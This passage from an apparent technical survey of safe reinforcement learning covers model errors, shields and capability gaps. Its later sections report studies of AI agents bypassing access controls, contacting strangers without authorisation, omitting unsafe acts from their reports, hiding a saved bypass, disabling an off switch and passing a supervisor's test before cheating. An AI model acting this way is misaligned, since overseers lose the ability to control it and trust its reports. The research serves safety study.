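| Weak preference, k = 0.25 | 20% | 18.0 | 0 |
| Stronger preference, k = 0.5 | 75% | 12.5 | 0 |
| Always the shortest | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

The partition is the same in every row, but the true risk rises fiftyfold. Recorded violations stay at zero because the program that counts them uses the same labels as the planner. Someone who looked only at the last two columns would see a robot getting faster with no recorded violations.

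The example also suggests looking for mistakes among the squares that the trained robot actually crosses. Checking those 10 squares will certainly include the bad one, while checking 100 squares at random has about a 10% chance of including it.

### Why optimisation concentrates visits on missed states

The example assumes that the mistake is on the shortest route. If it were equally likely to be on any route, the optimiser would have a 2% chance of using that route, the same as a robot that chooses at random. The damage would still be distributed differently. Among 50 such houses, random robots would do occasional damage in all of them, while optimising robots would do damage every time in one house and none in the other 49.

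A planner that optimises for speed also tends to pick mislabelled routes more often than a random choice would, because correct labels remove the other dangerous shortcuts and leave the missed ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of the 50 routes are fast, and 8 of those are fast because they cut across something fragile. The modeller spots 7 of the 8. The planner may now use 43 routes, of which only one, or 2.3%, is unsafe. But only three of the 43 are fast, including the unsafe one. If the three are equally fast and the planner picks one arbitrarily, it has a 33% chance of picking the unsafe route.

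Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) give an even smaller example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. An agent makes a single choice between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action, with reward 1 and cost 1. The training data never included the unsafe event, so the learned model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent therefore picks the unsafe action for its higher reward.

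The training program measures the real cost after each round and increases the penalty weight on cost. The weight rises forever, but the agent never changes its choice because the weight multiplies a modelled cost of zero. An accurate record of harm would reveal the problem, but the learner also needs a model in which the two actions have different costs.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses the common case in which the data contain no unsafe examples. It assumes that someone can supply the missing information by describing the safety constraint in ordinary language.

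Another response is to limit how much training can change which states the agent visits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests penalties for moving a policy's occupancy away from that of a reference policy, measured by χ² divergence. Without a penalty, training led to reward hacking in all the environments tested, meaning that policies scored well on the stated reward and badly on the true one. In the 50-route example, keeping the choice of route within a χ² divergence of 1 from random choice would cap the missed route at 16% of episodes, down from 100%, but would also lose most of the gain in speed. The limit helps only if the reference policy rarely visits missed states.

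### Wrong dynamics: running the model and reality side by side

Even if the labels are right, the transition function may be slightly wrong. The error at each step can be measured by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if the model omits a 0.1% chance that a push topples a box but is otherwise right, the distance for that push is 0.001.

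A *coupling* runs two random processes side by side in a way that makes them agree as often as possible. *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) uses one to prove a general version of the following argument:

1. Start a modelled robot and a real robot in the same state, with the same policy.
2. As long as they are in the same state, have them take the same action. Then draw a single next state for both wherever the two transition distributions overlap. If the distance is at most ε, they stay together with probability at least 1 − ε.
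3. If they separate, assume the worst and count the real run as unsafe.

After n steps, the robots are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the real robot reaches an unsafe state, then either the modelled robot reached it too or the two had separated. So

P(unsafe in reality) ≤ P(unsafe in the model) + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For a modelled risk of 1%, an error of at most 0.001 per step and 200 steps, the limit is

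0.01 + 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.191

A 1% risk in the model could therefore be about 19% in reality. The risk reaches that level if the real robot behaves exactly like the model except for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something at each of the 200 steps. Its total risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or 19.0%.

This table gives the most that model error can add to the risk, in percentage points:

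| Error per step, ε | 10 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 18.1 | 63.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 86.6 | almost 100 |

To keep the addition below one percentage point over 200 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00005. That is hard to establish by testing, because an engineer would have to try one action in one state about 60,000 times without seeing a particular unmodelled outcome to be 95% confident that the outcome is this rare.

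If some labels are also wrong, the real risk is at most the modelled chance of reaching L, plus the modelled chance of reaching M, plus 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### When the bound applies

The bound holds under these conditions:

- The model and the real environment start in the same state, and the same policy runs in both.
- The model's state description includes everything that determines the policy's actions and whether a state is unsafe.
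- The error is at most ε after every possible history, not just on average or in the states that someone tested.
- The number of steps is fixed. For any ε above 0, the bound approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

The value of ε must come from evidence about the real environment. If nobody has valid evidence about some state that the agent can reach, the error there could be as large as 1, and the bound then only limits the risk to 100%. A small error on the training data isn't enough, because the trained agent may reach states that the data don't cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the bound for errors measured under the policy that collected the data. This version needs an extra term for how much the new policy differs from the old one, so the more the optimiser changes the agent's behaviour, the weaker the bound gets.

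An experiment in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows how a model error can hide a violation. A planner had to steer round a forbidden disk and stay inside a square. It had the exact distance to each boundary, but its model got the speed wrong by 80%. The planned path was safe, but the real path cut into the disk or left the square in three of five runs. Errors in the boundary distances instead created false alarms, which made the planner stop short of the goal. This doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless, because these errors didn't make the planner miss unsafe states.

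### The simulation lemma

The coupling argument belongs to a family of results that began with the *simulation lemma* in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma requires every transition probability and reward in the model to be within α of its true value. If α is small enough, each policy covered by the lemma has nearly the same expected return in the model as in the real environment.

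The required α is of the order (ε / NTG)², where ε is now the permitted error in the return, N the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return. For 1,000 states, 200 steps and an error of 0.01 in an average reward between 0 and 1, α would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴, and nobody could measure probabilities that precisely. The lemma was useful to Kearns and Singh because the required precision grows only polynomially, which was enough to prove that their learning algorithm is efficient.

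They applied the lemma only to "known" states, in which the agent had tried every action many times, and replaced all other states with a single state that the agent can't leave. Their agent sometimes goes to unknown states to learn about them. A modeller who cares about side effects could use the same construction but label that single state unsafe.

Later versions of the lemma are easier to use. For costs between 0 and 1, a common one limits the difference in expected discounted cost to

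e / (1 − γ) + γε / (1 − γ)²

where e is the largest label error in any state and ε is again the total variation error per step. With γ = 0.99, a label error of 0.001 everywhere adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost, while a dynamics error of 0.001 adds up to 9.9. An error in the dynamics is more serious because the agent ends up in the wrong state and may stay on the wrong course.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula can greatly exaggerate the damage. It lets the model misplace another ε of probability at every step, until the total misplaced is more than 100%. They track how much the two distributions still overlap, as the coupling does, and get

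1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − e) / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

They prove that no smaller bound is possible with the same information. (Their distance is twice the total variation, so their formula has half that distance where this one has ε.) For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the older formula allows a difference of 198, although the cost can't exceed 100. The tight bound is about 66.

Neither formula works well for a missed state. The label error there is 1, so e is 1 and the tight bound rises to the largest possible cost, even if the agent never goes near that state. The occupancy formula is more useful for labels because it weights each state's error by how often the agent visits that state.

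Shmueli and Shperberg combine the two approaches in an exact formula. They study teams of agents that train mostly inside a *world model*, a simulator learned from data. The difference between real and modelled cost is the sum, over time steps, of the errors in the current cost and in the predicted next state. The next-state error counts only to the extent that it changes the predicted future cost. Both errors are averages over the states that the real system visits.

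They also turned the formula into a safety margin for the 14 steps their agents imagine ahead, but it was useless in practice. If the average transition error were above 0.16, the margin would be larger than any difference a model could produce, and they could not show from their data that the error was even below 1.

They could still measure the difference between predicted and real costs directly. In StarCraft battles and simulated robot tasks, the model predicted too low a cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was about a third of the real cost in the two settings for which they give a percentage. In StarCraft, the predicted costs of individual states were off by less than 1% of the real cost on average, so the main source of error was probably the model's prediction of the next state.

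An optimiser that searches for plans with low predicted cost will tend to find ones whose cost the model underestimates. This would explain the direction of the error, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated future costs as a key factor in violations during training.

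Shmueli and Shperberg respond by setting the penalty weight on cost from measured costs rather than costs the model predicts. This corrects some errors in the model, but only if the measured costs include the harm, which they would not in the 50-route example. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, separates hazards that nobody specified from hazards whose cost the model underestimates. Better predictions can fix only the underestimates.

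### Two real states that share one modelled state

Suppose the robot's model has a feature for whether a box is in the way but none for what the box contains. In one house in five the box holds glassware, which breaks if the robot pushes it, and in the others it holds towels. Like the rooms with a clean and a dirty rug, these two real states are a single state in the model, so they share a label. The modeller has these options (the numbers are again invented):

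| Choice | Houses with broken glass | Houses with a needless detour |
|---|---|---|
| Label pushing "safe" | 20% | 0% |
| Label pushing "unsafe" | 0% | 80% |
| Add a feature for the contents | 0% | 0% |

No label gives the result in the last row, because the robot would have to behave differently in two situations that look identical to it. The modeller could give pushing a cost of 0.2, which is the correct average across these houses. But the robot would still do the same thing in every house, and 0.2 would be wrong in a neighbourhood where half the boxes hold glassware.

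More data don't help either. The true probability that a push breaks something is 1 with glassware and 0 with towels, but the model can give only one probability for both. If it learns 0.2, its error is 0.8 in the houses with glassware. Even the best compromise, 0.5, leaves an error of 0.5 in every house. In general, if the behavior of two real states differs by a distance D, a model that merges them is wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. The coupling bound then becomes very weak after a single push and nearly worthless after a few.

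Kearns and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can observe the full state, which they admit may be impractical. However, a robot doesn't always have to see a feature directly, as long as the model includes it. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield for systems that sometimes misread their surroundings. The shield tracks which states are consistent with the observations so far and blocks actions that would be too risky given that uncertainty. Its guarantee holds if the true perception error rates are within ranges estimated from labelled data. In the example, such a shield could allow for glassware that the robot can't see, but only if the modeller had included the contents of the box.

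## Checking what a more capable agent can do outside the model

A partition that was right when the modeller drew it can become wrong if the agent gains new abilities, even if nobody changes a label. The owner might fit a robot with a stronger motor, an engineer might give a software agent access to an email account, or a company might train the same network for longer. The proof still holds for the actions in the model, but the agent can now do things the model leaves out. To judge whether the guarantee still applies, a reader has to compare the agent's real abilities with the ones in the model.

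### Comparing the agent with its model

Four parts of a model limit what the agent can do in it: the actions, the number of steps, the features that each action can change, and the other people and programs in the environment. A modeller can check them like this:

1. List what the model contains under each of the four headings. In a constrained MDP, most of this is in the transition function. For a shield, it is in the abstraction.
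2. Make the same lists for the real agent, going by what it has access to and not by what it has done so far. An agent with permission to delete files can delete them even if it never has.
3. For each ability that the model lacks, find the labels and transition probabilities that would be wrong if the agent used it.
4. In a copy of the environment where damage doesn't matter, block the agent's usual route to its goal and see which of these abilities it uses.
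5. Add each ability to the model and recalculate the policy or shield, or take the ability away from the agent.

This table applies the comparison to the robot in the switch room, with invented upgrades:

| Part of the model | What the model assumes | What the upgraded robot can do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | It pushes a box half a metre at most | Push a box down the stairs | The box is free, but its contents break |
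| Number of steps | A task takes 14 steps | Work alone all day | A tap left running floods the room after the modelled period |
| Features it can change | Only its location, the doors, the boxes, the carpet and the switch | Control the heating over the network | The heating has no label |
| Sensors it can change | None | Push a box in front of the camera that watches the carpet | A dirty carpet counts as clean |
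| Other actors | It is alone | Send for a second robot | The second robot crosses the carpet |

In the first row, the owner may have opened the boxes and correctly found that nothing inside would break if the robot pushed them half a metre. The model records only whether a box has moved, so a box pushed down the stairs is in the same modelled state as one pushed half a metre. The old label then covers an outcome that nobody checked. Any "free" or "safe" label may depend in this way on a limit to the agent's strength, speed or access.

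Features that once seemed beyond the agent's reach are a particular problem because modellers tend to leave them out. If the model included the heating as an unknown feature, and its transition function included the new network connection, Zhang and colleagues' planner would treat the heating as locked and the robot would leave it alone. A feature missing from the model doesn't have this protection.

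The fourth step can reveal a gap but can't prove that there are none, because it covers only the obstacles the tester thought of.

### What agents do when something blocks the usual route

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) in effect carried out the fourth step on a large scale. Their agents were language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for using a computer and the web. Nobody tried to trick the agents. Each received an ordinary request, such as summarising a file, and met one of seven ordinary errors, including a missing file, a missing web page and a lack of permission to read something.

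In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent took, attempted or planned at least one action graded as unsafe with medium or high severity. Examples include searching through unrelated private files, bypassing an access control and emailing strangers. In 406 successful runs without an error, there was only one behaviour graded as medium severity and none as high severity. Testing these agents only when everything worked would have revealed almost no unsafe behaviour.

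A language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with it on the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time, but a second language model agreed with it on whether a run contained any unsafe behaviour only 82% of the time. The 65% figure is therefore rough, but grading errors of this size can't explain the difference between the two sets of runs.

In one run, an agent got round a restriction without breaking it. The agent lacked permission to read a file, so it searched the computer, found that it had administrator rights, and used them to print the system's settings. These happened to include the secret value from the file, along with an unrelated access key. The agent gave the user the value without opening the file, so the run would have satisfied a constraint that locked the feature "file opened".

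The errors also made the agents take two to three times as many steps, on average, as they did on the same tasks without errors. Runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than the other runs with errors. A modeller who sets the number of steps from runs without errors will therefore set it too low for the runs where unsafe behaviour is most likely. Stopping every run after a fixed number of steps would avoid this, but in a preliminary analysis by Jha and colleagues it also made the agents much less useful.

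Long tasks may also cause an agent to lose the limits it was given. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to replace older text with summaries. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets out experiments in 16 kinds of workplace to test whether an agent can keep its goal while losing the limits on how it may pursue it. Part of the design separates the effect of summarising from the specific effect of dropping the limits. If an agent can lose its limits this way, a limit that exists only in its instructions may not last for the whole task, whereas a shield outside the agent would not depend on the agent's summaries.

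### Work that other people and programs do

In most of the models described so far, other people and programs are part of the environment. The transition function specifies their likely behavior, and the agent can't give them instructions. An agent that can send messages effectively gains some of their actions. If the robot's owner has locked the carpet and "send a message" is harmless in the model, the planner can prove that the robot never dirties the carpet, but a second robot can still dirty it at the first one's request.

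A shield has the same weakness. Its guarantee requires every action to pass through it, but it checks only the request to the second robot, not what that robot then does. The modeller could put the second robot behind a shield too, or include in the abstraction everything that robot might do after a request. The abstraction might then have to allow for so much that no safe strategy exists, and the modeller would then have to block the messages.

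Jha and colleagues found that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 contacted, or planned to contact, a third party without authorisation in 192 of the 912 runs in which they met an error, or about one in five. In one run, the agent couldn't download a dataset, so it found the owner's email address in a CV and wrote to ask for a copy.

Agents can also pass work from one run to the next. In a smaller trial with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, an agent bypassed a network block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. A model of the environment in which each run starts fresh would omit this channel, through which the first agent's run changes what the second agent can do.

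### Sensors, and a circuit that became a radio

Labeling states as safe or unsafe is only useful if the system can detect which state the environment is in. A shield relies on its observer function for this, and a cost limit relies on whatever counts the unsafe steps. If the agent can affect either of these, it can make an unsafe state look safe, perhaps by accident. The robot that pushes a box in front of the camera, for example, may only be moving the box out of its way.

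Sometimes the sensor is the agent's own report. In *Agent Meltdowns*, agents' final reports to the user omitted 41% of the unsafe behaviours the agents had successfully carried out. If the same rate applied elsewhere, 10 reported incidents would correspond to about 17 real ones. In one run, the agent received a web page in place of a missing dataset, analysed the page's code as if it were the data, and reported success.

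An older case from electronics shows that a system can use its sensors without understanding them. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The program tried wiring patterns for ten transistors on a real circuit board, scored each pattern's output, and combined the best ones to make the next generation. The aim was a steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The score also rewarded any strong output signal, because otherwise the search never got started.

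Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate steadily. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The program sampled each circuit's output for only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to get a good score.

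Some other circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, and some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The intended building blocks were ten transistors, but a circuit's score also depended on the board, the switches, the power supply, the measuring instrument and the computers nearby.

A complete list would have been hard to draw up in advance. When the experimenters later simulated a typical oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one, the simulated circuit didn't oscillate.

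Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which parts of the environment can affect the system. A robot trained only in a simulator therefore can't have learned to use a channel the simulator lacks, although it may still affect that channel by accident. If the robot keeps learning in a real house, it can discover the channel by trial and error, as the circuits did. So the comparison should count how much an agent learns in the real environment as one of its abilities.

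### Rising capability with a fixed mistake

The circuit experiments didn't vary how powerful the search was. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this for reinforcement learning in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They took four simulated tasks (controlling cars on a highway, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing an arcade game) and wrote nine rewards that differed from what they wanted. They trained networks of very different sizes on each reward. In some tests they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

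In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In four of these five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size. In one highway task, the true aim was short journeys, but the stated reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

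Stopping the car was always an available action, and every network had the same reward and environment, so testing the smaller networks would not have revealed the problem. Longer training had a similar effect in the arcade game under one of the rewards. The stated and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward fell. A modeller who concludes that a partition is safe because weaker agents never caused harm under it could be misled in the same way.

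These experiments used networks that are small by today's standards, and Pan and colleagues made the rewards wrong on purpose. They tested mistakes in rewards, not in safe and unsafe labels. But some of the rewards left out a concern, such as the political downside of pandemic restrictions, and this omission resembles a missing feature.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical argument for a similar conclusion. It considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which such an agent causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In the paper's example, a program that maintains an electricity grid's software would need considerable skill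 just to get a change accepted, so random actions are unlikely to do much damage.

The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. How much this result matters in practice depends on whether real systems meet its conditions. The theorem applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes, so it doesn't rule out objectives that depend directly on the agent's actions.

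### How stability can fail without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues' method protects a delicate state only if the state is stable, which depends partly on how much the agent changes its surroundings while it works. For example, a slow, quiet robot may never wake a sleeping baby, while a faster, louder one wakes the baby every day, even though neither has an incentive to do so.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces a broader concept for such cases, the *impact incentive*. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if its best behaviour would influence that variable, either as a means to its goal or as a predictable side effect. The faster robot has an impact incentive on the baby's sleep but no control incentive, so a designer who checks only for control incentives will miss the impact incentive.

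The available actions can also make stability impossible. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post *counterfactual control incentives* points out that if every article a recommender can show would change the user's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever article it shows. Adding new articles to its library could therefore make a previously harmless recommender harmful.

Armstrong and Gorman's own objection is about information. Their game company's program can keep promoting the mace because a player's new skill with it can stand in for the changed opinion. The designer's remedy would work if the choice were between two swords that handle identically, one of which is flashier and more expensive. Players would learn the same skill with either sword, so only their opinion would differ. With opinion held fixed, the program would gain nothing by promoting the flashier one.

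With the mace, the program has to predict what someone with the new skill and the old opinion would buy, and its data may contain no such person. If the data contain a few exceptions, the result may be strange. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the mace is but buys it because it looks good. The program might then choose every player's opponents based on that one artist's purchase.

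Greater ability could help the program estimate what the missing kind of player would do, given enough data and a good enough model, although Armstrong and Gorman expect the estimates to remain biased towards the old manipulative choices. But a more capable program also tracks more about each player, such as how long they hesitate or what they look at, and any of these details may reveal their opinion of the mace. The designer would have to find all of these substitutes and treat them as delicate too. One way to look for them is to test how well each of the program's other inputs predicts the delicate state. A commenter who worked through this remedy on paper noted that each variable the designer treats as delicate makes the program worse at its job.

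### Whether greater capability makes an agent safer

All this may well be too pessimistic. A more capable agent can predict the consequences of its actions better, so it is more likely to know that the box will fall down the stairs. It may also be better at working out what people want without anyone telling it.

This argument works if the agent's objective counts the harm. Better prediction then reduces the error in the dynamics, and the agent uses the improvement to avoid damage. In one of their nine cases, Pan and colleagues rewarded an aeroplane in an arcade game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. More skill improved both rewards because both depended on survival. If the objective leaves out the harm, however, better prediction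 only helps the agent find the highest-reward route, which may be the harmful one.

Today's language models have presumably learned something about what people object to, so the argument should apply better to them than to the highway controllers. The 2026 evidence only partly supports this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. This rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed about the same share of their tasks. A model's success at its tasks is therefore a poor guide to its side effects, though the result doesn't show that capable models are more dangerous.

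The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the rest. An agent that predicts consequences perfectly could still fail an ambiguous task, because it doesn't know which consequence the user wants. Asking the user, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does, addresses this directly.

Jha and colleagues compared OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and three sizes of GPT-5.4. Five of their 13 types of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common in the newer and larger models. These five depend most on technical skill, such as getting round access restrictions and exploring other parts of a system. The other eight showed no steady rise. Giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't reduce unsafe behaviour. They describe their evidence on capability as limited because they had fewer runs for each model other than GPT-5.

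A larger study at the UK AI Security Institute, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), examined what makes unsanctioned behaviour more likely. It collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings and varied 12 features of each setting independently. Six were strategic, meaning they affect whether bad behaviour would serve the model's goals. Examples are a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. The other six included the date in the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text.

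The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and this held as models became more capable. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals, though individual models varied a lot. Explicitly telling models not to act in ways people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects, in both weak and strong models. This somewhat supports the optimistic argument, because a model can act on a stated limit.

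It's hard to estimate from these results how often unsanctioned behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of the tests, so they adapted the settings to produce some. They are also less confident about the trends across models than about the effects on individual models.

The other reply to the pessimistic view is that a shield works for any policy, so the agent's capability shouldn't matter. This is correct as long as the model has no gaps. The theorem no longer applies if the agent can send for a second robot, or affect the shield's sensors in ways the model leaves out.

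### How the learning algorithm responds to blocked actions

If the abstraction does have a gap, it matters which policy the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action may differ from the one that takes place, for example because a supervisor or a shield replaces it. They compare four learning algorithms:

- *Q-learning* values each action as if the agent could freely take the best action at every later step.
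- *Virtual Sarsa* assumes that at each later step the agent will do what its own policy chooses.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the actions that really take place, including any replacements.
- An *evolution strategy* tries many policies and favours those that earn the most total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn to behave as if nothing ever replaced their actions. Empirical Sarsa takes future replacements into account but not the current one. The evolution strategy searches for the policy that earns the most reward given the replacements.

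A small game illustrates the difference. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In either place, it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor ends the real task and the agent loses 3.

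Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward, calculated from the rules of the game without discounting:

| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat; the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat; the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
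| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by passing the supervisor's test and then cheating. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here, despite their low rewards, because their failure makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

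But ignoring replaced actions is not always safe. Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms in two small worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. With Q-learning, a designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by treating the supervisor's interruptions as replaced actions, which the algorithm ignores, and the whisky's effects as part of the environment, which it learns about. This works only if the effect depends on the action the policy chooses in the current state, and not on the rest of the policy.

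These results come from very small worlds and up to 100 million training steps, so they may not carry over to large networks, but they suggest what to check when a shield replaces unsafe actions. An algorithm that takes the replacements into account has an incentive to steer towards states where the shield blocks less, and if the abstraction is wrong, these may include unsafe states that it missed. In the water-tank shield, for example, any observation that the abstraction rules out lifts every restriction, so an agent that could cause such an observation might learn to do so if it earned more reward without the shield. Q-learning would have no incentive to seek out that observation just to escape the shield, but it would keep choosing the blocked actions and would take them as soon as the shield stopped working.

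## Choosing the assumptions and writing them down

An engineer can compare a robot's abilities with its model only if someone has written down what the model assumes. Researchers who publish guarantees often write down only part of it. Li and colleagues, whose formula connects a proof about a model to a claim about a real machine, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024. They tagged each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one tag, which made 637 tags:

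| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling: how the model simplifies the system and how well it fits | 53.8% |
| External constraints: surroundings, people, faults, and fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical: dynamics, limits of the motors, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and a machine can rarely stay safe without sensing what is in front of it. Yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. A good exception is a proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which an engineer can check by counting.

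The survey covers what researchers wrote, so a missing assumption may only reflect a page limit. Li and colleagues also warn that their broadest tag, for how a model simplifies the system, may have absorbed some assumptions about sensing. The 8.5% could therefore be too low. They make four recommendations to people who publish guarantees:

1. State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the permitted starting states and test how much their range matters.
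2. State what the guarantee requires of the sensors, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate, and test what happens as their quality falls.
3. For a neural network, report measurable properties, such as how fast its output can change with its input and the conditions it is meant for.
4. Name each source of randomness and give it its own acceptable risk.

For the last of these they suggest the form

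Pr_data[ Pr_run[the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the acceptable risk in a single run and δ is the acceptable risk that the data were misleading. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have a guarantee of this form.

### Things nobody has labelled

The modeller has to decide how the agent should treat anything without a label. Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves unknown features alone. In a constrained MDP the default is usually the opposite, because a state's cost is zero unless someone sets it.

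A cautious default is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the effort it wastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot would do 200 dollars' worth of damage by pushing a box with fragile contents, and that walking round the box wastes 10 cents' worth of time. For a single task, the detour is worthwhile if the chance that the contents are fragile is above 0.05%. If the robot walks round the box every day for a year, the detours waste 36.50 dollars' worth of time and are worthwhile only if that chance is above about 18%. A default that makes sense on the first day can therefore be a bad permanent label, so someone should check what is in the box fairly soon.

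*Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, 2018) applies the cautious default to changes instead of states. The agent keeps a list of the objects around it and, for each one, a probability for every class it might belong to, such as "vase" or "broken vase". The agent receives a penalty in proportion to the probability its actions move from one class to another. There is no penalty for changes on a *whitelist*, which people build by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes. Each whitelist entry covers a change in one direction only, so the whitelist can allow an agent to mend a chair without allowing it to break one.

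In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. With a whitelist, the agent finished every level without a side effect at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

TurnTrout argues that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This is true only of changes that the agent's classes can express. In an exception from the post itself, an agent that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but receives no penalty, because the object is still a hard drive. Slow damage can also go unpenalized, because the method treats small shifts in probability as sensor noise. Like the default that Zhang and colleagues use, a whitelist can't protect what nobody described.

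The default has other drawbacks. People may never get round to allowing some valuable change, which would leave them in what TurnTrout calls a tolerable but suboptimal future. The agent could propose additions to the list, but people may approve bad ones, and the agent might try to manipulate them unless it is indifferent to their answer.

The most serious objection is that the penalty applies to changes made by anyone. If the owner starts to break up an old chair for firewood, the agent can avoid a penalty by stopping the owner. TurnTrout calls such an agent *clingy* and suggests that it might put objects into protective storage before starting its task. One remedy is to compare the outcome with a baseline of what would have happened without the agent, but the agent then needs to predict that baseline reliably.

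### How finely to divide, and when context matters

The effect of a label also depends on how finely the agent divides the world. Suppose a whitelist doesn't allow the agent to break up a tiled floor. If the agent later represents the floor as many separate tiles, removing one no longer counts as breaking anything up, so the unchanged whitelist no longer protects the floor. TurnTrout considers it difficult to prove that a whitelist will keep working after such a change in representation.

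Finer divisions can separate situations that need different labels, such as boxes of glassware and boxes of towels, but they take more work. For each box in the switch room, the modeller could ask whether the contents are fragile, whether the robot might push the box more than half a metre, and whether it stands near the stairs. These yes-or-no questions give eight cases. But if the box holds only towels, the distance and the stairs don't matter, so five cases are enough. The modeller should split a case only if the two halves might need different labels.

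A label can also depend on context. Pushing a box may be fine when the room is empty but not when a toddler is sitting behind it. The modeller can lock the box at all times, which wastes effort, or make the label depend on whether a child is present, which requires the robot to detect children. If the detector misses 2% of the children present, the robot will use the wrong label in those cases. A context-dependent label therefore adds an assumption about perception, the kind that Li and colleagues found least often.

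### Methods that need fewer labels

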